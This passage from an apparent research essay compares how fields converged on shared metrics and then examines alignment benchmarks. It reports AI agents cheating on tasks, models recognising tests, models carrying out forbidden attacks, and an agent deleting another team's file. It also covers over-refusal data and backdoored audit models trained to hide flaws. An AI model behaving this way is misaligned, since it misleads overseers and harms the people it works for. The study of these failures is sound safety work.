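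CASP meets nearly all the conditions. Experimental structures are expensive, but laboratories determine them for their own research, so they cost the contest little. The score is automatic, and contestants cannot tune their programs to the answers because these are unpublished. Biologists broadly agree that a prediction should match the experiment. The US National Institutes of Health help fund the contest. The organizers control the test proteins but don't award research grants. Assessors may introduce new metrics, but where possible they also apply the previous contest's criteria to show what difference the change makes.

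The field converged on this contest, and GDT_TS became its best-known score. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the median of the best scores rose above 90 in 2020, when Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold2. Koch and Peterson quote the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who thought protein folding suited DeepMind perfectly because the problem already had "clear objectives and metrics", which he said is almost never the case in science.

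Koch and Peterson worry that biologists may now rely on AlphaFold without understanding how proteins fold. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, emphasizes a benefit of narrowing. He told The Scientist (*How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*) that researchers would have spent years on some ideas they were enthusiastic about if the contest results had not clearly shown that they were "duds".

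GDT_TS never became the field's only standard. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, ranked predictions of single proteins in the 2024 contest by nine measures. A stricter version of GDT and two other measures each had a weight of 1/6, and the remaining six shared the other half. Most of the measures agreed so closely that dropping any one of them hardly changed the ranking, which left little reason to dispute the weights. The exception was MolProbity, which checks whether a structure is physically plausible. A higher weight would have changed the ranking considerably, so the assessors kept it at 1/16.

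The result suggests that conflict over the goal can be measured by checking whether rival metrics rank systems in the same order. They largely did in CASP, and they did in ImageNet's early contests. Bias tests for language models mostly disagreed with one another, as did tests of similar sparse autoencoders. Some of that disagreement was noise, but a field whose metrics conflict this much will have trouble choosing one.

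Scores for single proteins have hardly improved since 2022, probably because the predictions are about as accurate as the experiments allow. CASP has therefore added harder problems, which need different metrics. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* uses GDT_TS for single proteins, TM-score for nucleic acids and DockQ for complexes of several molecules. In the latest results, which 毛 and 杨 reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in November 2026 (*我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*), a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing center in Tianjin came first in several categories, each with its own ranking.

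CASP fits the conditions, but because it meets so many of them, it can't show which ones matter.

### Recommender systems after the Netflix Prize

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, are more informative because the field lost its sponsor. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million to the first team that could predict hidden ratings 10% more accurately than its own program. The metric was root-mean-square error:

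RMSE = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)²]

where rᵢ is a viewer's actual rating, r̂ᵢ is the predicted one, and N is the number of ratings. Until a team won in 2009, researchers had cheap ground truth, a fast score, and a company with money and a secret test set.

But RMSE was a poor guide to which films a service should recommend. Suppose a viewer would give one film 5 stars and another 4. Program A predicts 4.4 and 4.6, so its RMSE is 0.6. Program B predicts 4 and 3, so its RMSE is 1. Program A has the lower RMSE but would recommend the film the viewer likes less.

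*Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that researchers are using metrics based on prediction error less. Measures of the recommended list, such as precision (the share of recommendations that the user liked), are now common. But papers often leave out details that readers need to compare results. Of the 50 reproducibility papers whose methods the survey examined, 29 did not report how they had split the data between training and testing.

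Researchers who study recommender systems agree only partly on which datasets to use. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that a few datasets are very popular, but 46.1% appear only once. According to *FINALLY* (2026), 22 of the 58 full papers at the field's main conference in 2024 used datasets from Amazon, and 20 used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Only eight papers explained why their datasets suited the experiment.

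Word error rate is still the standard metric in speech recognition decades after DARPA's first contests, while RMSE became less dominant in recommender systems after the Netflix Prize ended. A likely reason is that an accurate transcript is useful in itself, whereas an accurate predicted rating is useful only if it leads to a better recommendation. The end of the prize may also have contributed, and one case is not enough to separate the two explanations.

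### Satellite models

Research on general-purpose models of satellite images is the clearest recent example of fragmentation, with 401 benchmarks across 152 papers and a Gini coefficient of 0.51. The three most popular benchmarks account for only 10.6% of all evaluations. On average, only 27% of a paper's benchmarks are among the ten most used.

Corley and colleagues call this a coordination failure and count themselves among those responsible. The field has labeled images and automatic scores, but no outside body runs a common test. Existing collections such as GEO-Bench supply datasets and some code, but researchers still write their own training procedures. Outsiders often can't compare the models themselves, because 39% of the papers release no trained model. It is also hard to tell why one model is better than another, because 94 of the 126 papers that name their training data used a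 combination that no other paper used.

If poor coordination is the whole problem, a neutral group with a shared testing program could fix it. But the field may also have too many goals for a single metric. Its models map crops, floods and forests from different sensors, and a high score on small image patches doesn't guarantee an accurate map. Corley and colleagues recommend a shared core of tests, plus others for particular uses.

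The conditions correctly predict fragmentation here, but the field lacks both a sponsor and a single goal. Building the shared program would be a better test. If papers still used hundreds of different benchmarks several years later, lack of coordination would probably not have been the main obstacle.

### Seven fields and seven conditions

A sample of at most ten fields is too small to establish causes, but chance alone would rarely produce a perfect match. If coin tosses decided whether each of the original seven fields met a condition, that condition would have a 1 in 128 chance of matching all seven outcomes. With seven such conditions, the chance of at least one perfect match would be about 5%.

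Hindsight is a bigger worry than chance, because anyone who rates these fields already knows which ones converged. That knowledge can make it seem that a metric that spread must have tracked what users wanted. Some ratings are also debatable. For example, someone who thinks speech recognition should have been about understanding commands would say that its researchers did disagree over the goal.

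The conditions also tend to occur together. When people agree on the goal, they can more easily write down correct answers, and a program can then score systems against them. Funders who want measurable progress are more likely to support such a field. The cases aren't independent either, since IBM researchers introduced both perplexity and BLEU, and DARPA paid for evaluations of speech, translation and dialogue.

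The list may also be incomplete, because a common score may attract researchers only if they can improve their results. Koch and Peterson describe a 2017 sociology contest, the Fragile Families competition, which asked researchers to predict how children's lives would turn out. It had ground truth and an automatic score, but the machine learning of the time could do little with such sparse data. In CASP, by contrast, predictions kept getting more accurate, according to NIGMS, the part of the National Institutes of Health that funds CASP.

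### What is necessary and what only helps

Agreement on the goal comes closest to being necessary for convergence. No field in the table converged without it. Fairness researchers had exact formulas and shared data, but they did not agree on the goal and did not converge on a metric. Researchers can define quality somewhat differently, as long as they would mostly prefer the same systems.

A score probably also has to match users' preferences well enough to rank the systems researchers are comparing at the time. BLEU did this for similar translation systems but often failed to do it for open-ended conversation systems.

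A metric probably has to be fast and automatic for most papers to report it. All seven fields had a metric like this, so comparing them can't show whether it is necessary. The best evidence comes from Arena. Chatbot companies accept its ratings, but most dialogue papers don't report them because researchers cannot compute them on their own. Ground truth can be imperfect, but it needs to be easy to obtain for whoever runs the test.

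An outside body mainly speeds up agreement. DARPA gave speech researchers a common test within about two years, but perplexity, FID and SPEC spread without a government sponsor. A sponsor is most useful when researchers share a goal but nobody wants to switch first. In the example with two metrics, a funder who required the better one in half of all papers would make it worthwhile for the rest to follow.

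Resistance to gaming and a way to replace the metric affect whether agreement stays useful more than whether it forms. A good replacement procedure may even weaken agreement on a single number. Translation researchers have the best-developed procedure in the table, and they no longer share one metric as they did in 2020. CASP reduces this problem by reporting the old criteria alongside the new ones, so researchers can still compare results across contests.

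## How does alignment research measure itself today?

Alignment researchers mostly test models for particular kinds of bad behavior, and most kinds have several benchmarks. Many benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model could get a perfect score on these by refusing everything, so others measure how often it refuses requests that only look harmful. Honesty benchmarks such as TruthfulQA use questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

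In tests for cheating, testers give a model a task and look for forbidden shortcuts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models in AISI's tests of hacking ability cheated. When asked afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time. Developers also test for deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two of its newest models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception" (a blocker is an obstacle to finishing a task).

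Other tests put a model in an invented situation that might lead it to misbehave. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 decisions per model in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak information. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated security tests in which some targets were off limits. GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

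### Is safety one quality?

A single score could summarize these tests if models that did well on one also did well on the others. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026) checked this for refusal and honesty, using eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, then looked for a few underlying qualities that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. One quality explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%.

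One of the three is strictness. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a correlation of about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so improving one safety score can make another worse.

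Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The truthfulness group also didn't match the benchmarks' stated purposes, because Do-Not-Answer, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, grouped with TruthfulQA instead of with the other refusal tests. The remaining quality, "contextual harm", is less certain. It is based on only two benchmarks, the only two of the eight that a program scores by matching text, so they may correlate partly because of that scoring method.

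*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates each model's "latent safety ability" separately for each benchmark. Abilities on two safety benchmarks can be unrelated or even opposed, so the term does not refer to a single quality.

### One label, several quantities

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogs 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018, 57 of them in 2023. Only seven earned the rating "Popular", which requires a benchmark to be a clear community standard or to have many citations. The code for 137 of the 195 is stale, and 165 test models only in English.

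Solanke mainly complains that benchmarks use the same name for different quantities. In NESSiE, the "safe score" measures whether a model keeps forbidden information to itself. CASTLE's "safety score" measures safety for a particular user and weights every component equally, while MedSafetyBench's covers medical safety and uses unequal weights. Nobody can convert these scores into one another.

"Attack success rate", which describes attempts to get around a model's safeguards, is just as ambiguous. Suppose a tester tries 20 strategies five times each, and 12 of the 100 attempts succeed, all with three of the strategies. The success rate is 12% if counted by attempt and 15% if counted by strategy. If 40% of attempts had succeeded before the developer added a defense, one could also report that the defense cut successful attacks by 70%. Solanke found benchmarks that count in each of these ways,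 and others that grade how harmful the answer was.

Combining scores raises similar problems. If a model withholds what it should in 80% of cases and helps when it should in 80%, it could get both halves of a pair right anywhere from 60% to 80% of the time. NESSiE therefore also reports the share of pairs in which a model gets both halves right. A model that always refuses scores zero on this measure.

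Published cheating rates differ even more. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1%of successful runs. The audits covered different models and calculated their rates from different totals. In Kouremetis's data, models passed 41.5% of runs but only 26.1% without cheating. Runs that succeeded by cheating were therefore 37.1% of successes but 15.4% of all runs. The measured tendency to cheat also fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when Kouremetis's instructions listed the banned actions and threatened automatic failure.

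An audit's reviewers or software can also miss cheating. NIST cautions that its figures reflect what its current tool detected, not how any model behaves in absolute terms, and AISI treats its own results as lower bounds.

### What the scores leave out

Even with better labels, these scores would not measure risk. Engineers usually describe a risk by how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks by this standard. They found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

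A pass-fail rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × (share of real requests)

They took refusal rates for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and estimated the shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

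| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. The paper's printed figures, about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, don't match its inputs. The model refuses requests about violence least often, but people would receive about six times as many unrefused answers to sexual requests as to violent ones. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test ones, and it still counts a mild request the same as a dangerous one.

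Most benchmarks look only for problems that people already know about. Yu and colleagues put 170 of the 210 in this category and only two in the one for failures nobody had foreseen. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks. None of the questions covered the abilities most relevant to losing control of an AI, such as evading human oversight or copying itself.

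Benchmarks also usually test a model on its own, although people use it as part of a larger system. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two medical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other has instructions to ask about the patient's history and medications first. A test of the model alone can't distinguish the two assistants.

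Two trained coders checked what 16 alignment benchmarks score. None scored whether a model helps users check its answers, for example by citing sources or admitting uncertainty. Of the 11 benchmarks in the main group, only one gave even partial credit for letting users control how the model reaches an answer. The benchmarks that tested interaction covered different parts of it. For example, only CURATe tested whether a model adapts to a particular user.

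In a separate experiment, the researchers gave three leading models the same instruction to help users verify answers. One model's score for doing so rose to the maximum, but another's did not change, so developers can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with another. The 11 benchmarks in the main audit mostly concern helpfulness, truthfulness and conversation, which makes the audit's results more relevant to whether assistants serve their users than to whether models have hidden aims.

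### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise simply because models are becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting such improvements as progress in safety, and proposed a way to detect it.

They first gave each model a capability score. This was a weighted sum of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, with the weights that best separated the models, and it captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then computed how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. Without ties, the rank correlation is

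ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. If their safety ranks are 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, it is 0.3.

The correlation with capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which AI judges grade conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Many researchers used both to measure alignment with human preferences. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low, and noted that capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. (The comparison is a little unfair, because a score built from 12 tests is less noisy than a single test and should correlate better with anything related to capability.)

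A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. The companies with the most capable models may also work hardest on safety, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have one too. The method is best at exposing weak claims of better alignment. If a company's only evidence is a score that nearly always rises with capability, the company may have done nothing for safety except train a larger model.

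Wang and colleagues later found that the result can depend on the choice of metric. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, the average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, the academic knowledge test. The share of safe records that models labeled safe correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 with the first nine models, so it also depended heavily on which models they included.

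R-Judge's official metric has a more basic flaw. It is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels everything unsafe is right 52.7% of the time (a precision of 0.527) and misses nothing (a recall of 1):

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

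Three benchmarks for AI agents also ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it recognized only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe, the worst result of any model, and was second worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its data. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect limited ability, because a model that can't complete a harmful task will look safe even if it is willing to try.

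Not every safety measure improves with capability. Across 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse in the scenarios about blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44. A developer could not improve a model's score on these scenarios just by making it more knowledgeable.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The strongest recent candidate for a common measure is a cheating rate that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large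 file that another team was still using. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
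| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test has much of what other alignment tests lack. One outside party runs the same private tasks on 20 models from rival companies and publishes the results for each environment. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, but small differences are less reliable, since the error range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

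An average cheating rate can hide important differences between models. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model has one flaw that its developer could find and perhaps fix, while the second cheats unpredictably.

The ranking also doesn't hold on every other test. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and most of Anthropic's newest models, but they were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

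Anyone who treats the cheating rate as evidence about alignment in general has to accept the claim in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic research cited by Faisal gives this claim some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. The reverse claim, that a model that rarely cheats is safe, is much weaker. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out more forbidden attacks than its predecessors, yet a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the best score in the tracker. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different versions and AISI had switched off some safeguards. But a low cheating rate on ordinary tasks can't rule out other kinds of misconduct.

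Cheating may also be a small part of what goes wrong in practice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labeled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions, and 6.0% as reward hacking, the technical term for this kind of cheating. Nobody verified the complaints, and the true share of cheating could be higher because users may not notice it.

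### Rare failures, test recognition and values

The most serious failures may be too rare for a test to find. If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n independent test conversations include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance below 5%, a tester needs about 3/p conversations. A failure that happens once in a million conversations would therefore take about three million test conversations to catch reliably, yet a chatbot that has ten million conversations a day would fail about ten times in that day. The complaints about AI agents include 121 that the classifier rated severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These complaints can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed successfully.

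A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which speech recognizers and image classifiers did not do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests. Its measured rate will be 0.2%. Running more tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise but no closer to 2%. If a later model recognized 99% of tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.02%, which would look like a tenfold improvement even though its behavior in real use was the same.

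Statistics can sometimes reveal unusual caution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be especially cautious on only part of a test, then looked for improbable patterns, such as unsafe answers to easy questions and safe answers to hard ones. They caught at least 80% of these models while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary ones. But a model that is more cautious on every question produces no odd pattern, so auditors can detect the change only by comparing its results with earlier ones. The models in the study were also following simple instructions, which is easier to detect than a habit a model has learned for itself.

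Training can make a score misleading even when a model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Developers often use an automated monitor to penalize cheating during training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that outsiders can hardly tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

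The last obstacle is disagreement over whose values count. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system is aligned only with particular people and only to some degree. For example, a shopping assistant that recommends the most profitable product is aligned with the shop but not with the customer. People also disagree about how many harmless requests a model should refuse to block one additional harmful request. No theorem shows that these demands conflict, as one does for definitions of fairness, and a better model might refuse fewer harmless requests without answering more harmful ones. But until a model satisfies everyone, a single score has to favor some people's priorities over others'.

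### Alignment on the seven conditions

By the conditions that the other fields suggested, alignment as a whole rates as follows:

| Condition | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Cheap ground truth | Partly: a broken rule is easy to identify, a hidden aim is not |
| Fast automatic score | Yes: programs and AI judges grade most tests |
| Outside body with money and test data | Partly: outsiders run tests, but companies control access |
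| Little conflict over the goal | No: people disagree about whose values count and how to weigh them |
| Tracks what users want | No: nobody has shown that the scores predict behavior in real use |
| Hard to game | No: training can hide bad behavior, and models may recognize tests |
| Way to test and replace the metric | Partly: researchers audit benchmarks, but hold no regular contest |

The automatic scores are less reliable than they appear. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 did not report a chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. Caban chose the papers to illustrate common problems, so the share may be lower across the field.

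Outside testing is changing quickly. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that evaluators have mostly worked from outside the companies, testing models before release. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR was getting access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. AI companies decide which evaluators to admit, whereas DARPA paid the groups it tested and set the terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI has published its own list of areas and principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

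The "no" ratings for the goal and for tracking what users want matter most, because only those two conditions separated all four fields that agreed on one metric from the three that did not. If the pattern holds, researchers will not agree on one metric for all of alignment soon.

### Would a full measure be circular?

Some of these obstacles are practical, and better tests might reduce them. A more fundamental objection is that developing a complete measure of alignment would require first solving much of the alignment problem.

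A complete measure of alignment would have to determine, for any action in any situation, whether it was what the right people wanted. That requires a full account of what they want, including in situations nobody has imagined, and the lack of such an account is a large part of the alignment problem. A developer who had one that a program could compute would use it to train models as well as test them. Until then, any measure can reflect only its designers' partial understanding of what people want, and a model could satisfy it while violating wishes it leaves out. LaCroix goes further and calls complete alignment with everyone "incoherent" for sufficiently complex systems, which would make a complete measure of it impossible.

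The problem recurs when AI systems do the judging. If researchers use one model to check whether another is honest, they need to know that the judge is honest too. Using a third model to check the judge raises the same question about the third model.

The best reply is that people can often recognize a failure without being able to define success. Translation researchers never had a complete theory of good translation, but they could test a metric because bilingual readers could tell which of two translations was better. Likewise, nobody needs a theory of human values to know that an agent should not delete another team's file or falsely report that it has finished a task. A measure built from such cases isn't circular, because people can identify the failures without it.

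Researchers can similarly avoid needing another judge to check each judge by testing a judge on cases where they already know the answer. Solanke describes AuditBench, which measures how well automated investigators and their tools uncover hidden behaviors in models. Because the researchers already know the behaviors, an investigator that misses them fails regardless of its own values.

Measuring alignment is also more distinct from achieving it than the objection implies. Speech researchers could measure success almost completely, by comparing output with correct transcripts, decades before their recognizers worked well. A perfect test of alignment would make training much easier, but a model could still learn to do well in training for the wrong reasons.

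The reply works only where people can recognize a failure. It is much weaker when a system's work is too complicated for its overseers to check, because they would not know which actions to count as failures. Success on known cases is also limited evidence about unknown ones, since an investigator may find every behavior that researchers planted and still miss one that arose on its own in training.

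## Which parts of alignment could get a common yardstick, and what would it cost?

Researchers can't agree on the right answers for alignment as a whole, but they can get right answers for some parts of it. For example, they can collect cases of a known failure or build a model with a known flaw.

| Problem | Where right answers could come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing known failures, such as flattery | People label examples | A new failure has no examples |
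| Catching cheating | The task's rules and a record of the agent's actions | Reviewers can miss it |
| Catching lies | What the model answers when nothing pushes it to lie | A model may have no settled belief |
| Finding hidden behavior | Researchers plant the behavior themselves | Natural flaws may differ |
| Supervising a more capable model | Researchers withhold answers from a weak supervisor | Nobody has the answers for truly superhuman work |
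| Preventing unforeseen failures | Nowhere, until one happens | – |
| Choosing whose values to follow | Nowhere; people have to decide | – |

Lotfi and colleagues argue that tests of intelligence have a ground truth that doesn't depend on who runs them, whereas people have to work out the criteria for alignment by deliberating. Their argument clearly holds for the last problem in the table, but less so for the first five, where most people would agree on the obvious cases.

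### Auditing models with planted flaws

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behavior in a model. If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something, so researchers test auditors on models in which they have planted flaws.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. One flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and a third subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

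To plant each behavior, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behavior. Many of these models confessed when asked, which a model with a real hidden aim might not do, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. The milder method used only examples of good, unrevealing answers, and the stronger one also penalized confessions. With 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession, there were 56 models.

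An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questions a model without being told its flaw and writes ten guesses about what the flaw is. A second AI checks whether any guess is correct. Each pairing of a model with a set of tools gets 16 runs, and its score is the share of those runs with at least one correct guess.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
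| Also text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Also text completion, without the helper | about 35% |
| Also summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Also a version of the model steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and its output may include information it has learned to withhold in conversation. The helper model writes many varied openings and collects the continuations. Without the helper, the investigator did not use text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

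Some tools made the investigator worse by giving it false leads. For example, models steered toward honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't. Petri, which puts a model through invented scenarios, helped with some behaviors and hurt with others. The investigator recognized models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs when it had Petri's summaries, up from 17. But it recognized models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

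AuditBench also tests interpretability tools in a way AxBench couldn't, because nobody tells the investigator which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. In one group of models, they raised detection of hidden opposition to AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but three other tools raised it to 14 or 15. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests, the autoencoder found relevant features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

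Every one of the 56 models has a planted flaw, and an investigator who guesses wrong nine times loses no points if the tenth guess is right. The score therefore measures how often an investigator finds a flaw, but not how often it would report one in a sound model, which matters in real audits. Adding some models with no planted flaw would help, though even those would not be perfectly clean, because Llama has quirks of its own.

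### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

AuditBench contains evidence that a flaw's origin matters. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that learned their behavior from documents and had milder training against confession. With models that learned it from conversations and had stronger training against confession, it succeeded only 22.2% of the time. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors, so the difference comes from how the researchers trained the models. The ranking of the tools also changed. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% of the flaws in the easier group, but in the harder group no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

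Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a flaw that arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that natural flaws could be harder to find than any they planted. They cite research showing that narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals, whereas a natural flaw might be more spread out. Their main results also come from a single base model. Each planted behavior can be described in one sentence, because somebody had to think of it before planting it, but a natural flaw may not be so easy to describe.

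Some of the behaviors planted in AuditBench, such as flattering people and inventing citations, also occur in ordinary chatbots. An auditor that misses them in the benchmark would probably miss them elsewhere. A tool's failure on the benchmark is more convincing evidence than its success. To check whether success carries over to real models, researchers could collect flaws that developers found in those models by other means, then test whether the tools that do best on planted flaws also find the real ones. This would be a form of meta-evaluation, like WMT's checks of translation metrics against human ratings.

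### Performance gap recovered

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on labels produced by a weak one. Some of the labels are wrong, and researchers hope the strong model will perform better than the weak one instead of copying its mistakes.

The usual metric, which researchers have used since a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, is performance gap recovered (PGR):

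PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's score, "achieved" is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after learning from correct labels. If these are 60, 70 and 80, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50%. A strong model that only matches its teacher gets 0.

The metric has known answers, an automatic score and a clear goal, which are most of what made word error rate successful. But two PGRs are comparable only if they come from the same pair of models and the same data. The PGR is also sensitive to noise when the teacher scores close to the ceiling. With a teacher at 78 and a ceiling at 80, a random error of one point in the achieved score changes the PGR by 50 percentage points. Results may also depend on how much the models differ in size. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found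 that its method improved a strong model more when the teacher was closer to it in size. This is discouraging, since the method would be most needed where the gap is large. A teacher may also have to label material unlike anything it has trained on, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that weak models' performance varies more in that situation.

AI agents have produced the most striking PGR so far. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, reaching 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

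The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever worked on that test. Results on other tasks are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, and the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. (Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, but it appears to be one that had scored 0.78.) They suspect they applied the method poorly, so this single trial doesn't settle whether such methods work on large models.

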